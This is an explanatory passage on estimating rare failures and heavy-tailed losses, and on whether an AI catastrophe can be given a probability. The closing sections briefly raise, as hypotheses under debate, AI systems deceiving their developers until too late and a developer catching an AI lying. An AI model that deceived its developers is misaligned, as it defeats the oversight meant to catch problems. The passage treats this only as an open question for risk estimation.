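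The rare failure causes a loss of 100,000 units when it occurs, so it contributes less expected loss than the common failure only if its probability is below one in 10 million. By the rule of three, confirming that would take 30 million runs without the rare failure. After 3,000 such runs, the bound still allows it to contribute up to 100 units per run.

When a failure's probability is uncertain, expected harm depends on the average probability. Suppose a calculation puts a failure at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The average is then about one in a million. Nearly all the expected harm comes from the possibility of a mistake, so checking the calculation could be more useful than making it more precise.

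### Losses without a finite average

So far, we have treated the loss from each failure as fixed. Real losses vary, and some follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss above x is 1/x^a. The average loss is a/(a − 1) when the **tail index** a is above 1, and infinite when a is 1 or less.

The next table divides the average between losses of different sizes.

| Size of loss | Index 2 | Index 1 | Index 0.5 |
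|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.18 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.018 | 2.3 | 21.6 |
| All sizes | 2 | infinite | infinite |

With a tail index of 2, most of the average comes from small losses. With an index of 1, each tenfold range of loss sizes contributes the same amount, so the average grows without limit as larger losses are included. With an index of 0.5, the rarest losses contribute the most, and the total of many losses is on average about twice the largest one.

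Past losses are then a poor guide to future ones. With an index of 1, the average of 1,000 losses is typically about 9, and the average of 100 million about 20. Every finite record has a finite average, so the record alone cannot show that the true average is infinite.

Real losses are finite because an accident can't destroy more than what exists. If we cap losses at 1 million units, the average loss is about 15 with an index of 1 and about 2,000 with an index of 0.5. Raising the cap to 10 billion increases these averages to about 24 and 200,000. With the lower index, expected harm therefore depends mostly on the largest physically possible loss, which we can't learn from ordinary accidents.

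### Can an unprecedented catastrophe have a probability?

A failure that nobody has seen can still have a definite probability. For example, a language model with fixed settings assigns a probability to every possible response, including those it will never write. But nobody can rerun the process that would lead to an event such as AI wiping out humanity, and people disagree about whether such an event has a meaningful probability.

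Some argue that a lack of precedent doesn't imply a lack of knowledge. If aliens saw a rock the size of the Moon heading for their planet, which no meteor had ever hit, they could still predict extinction with confidence if they knew enough physics. Similarly, people know a good deal about algorithms, economics and politics, which all affect how likely an AI catastrophe is.

The sceptics reply that the aliens agree about gravity and at most have to measure the rock's mass and speed, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about which mechanisms exist. One theory might be that AI systems will deceive their developers until it is too late, and another that institutions will catch the problems in time. If both theories predict everything we have seen so far equally well, none of it changes the odds between them. Unlimited computing power wouldn't provide the evidence needed to distinguish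 them.

Suppose the first theory gives a 50% chance of catastrophe and the second gives 0.01%. Somebody who thinks the theories equally likely arrives at 25%. Somebody who gives the first theory only a 1% chance of being true arrives at about 0.5%. If the two theories always predict the same observations, no amount of observation will bring these estimates closer together.

This is a good argument against expecting everyone to agree on a number, but each person can still make an estimate that follows from their beliefs and could guide their decisions. The theories probably also differ in some of their predictions about what happens before a catastrophe. Suppose a warning sign has an 80% chance of appearing by next year under the first theory and a 20% chance under the second. If the sign appears, the two estimates rise to about 40% and 2%.

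The sceptics also object that people may disagree about what a warning sign means. If a developer catches an AI system lying, one person will conclude that deception is common and another that monitoring works. Specifying in advance what the signs are and what they mean would help, and the sceptics themselves suggest looking for precursors that both sides accept. People also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a catastrophe, because we could predict exactly where every atom will be and still not know whether the result is one.

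Many decisions don't require an exact probability. If a precaution would certainly prevent a catastrophe, and the catastrophe would do 100,000 times as much harm as the precaution, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 1 in 100,000. The two people who started at 25% and 0.5% disagree by a factor of 50, but both should take it. Their disagreement would affect the decision only if somebody had good reason to put the probability below 1 in 100,000, and 3,000 clean test runs would not justify that.
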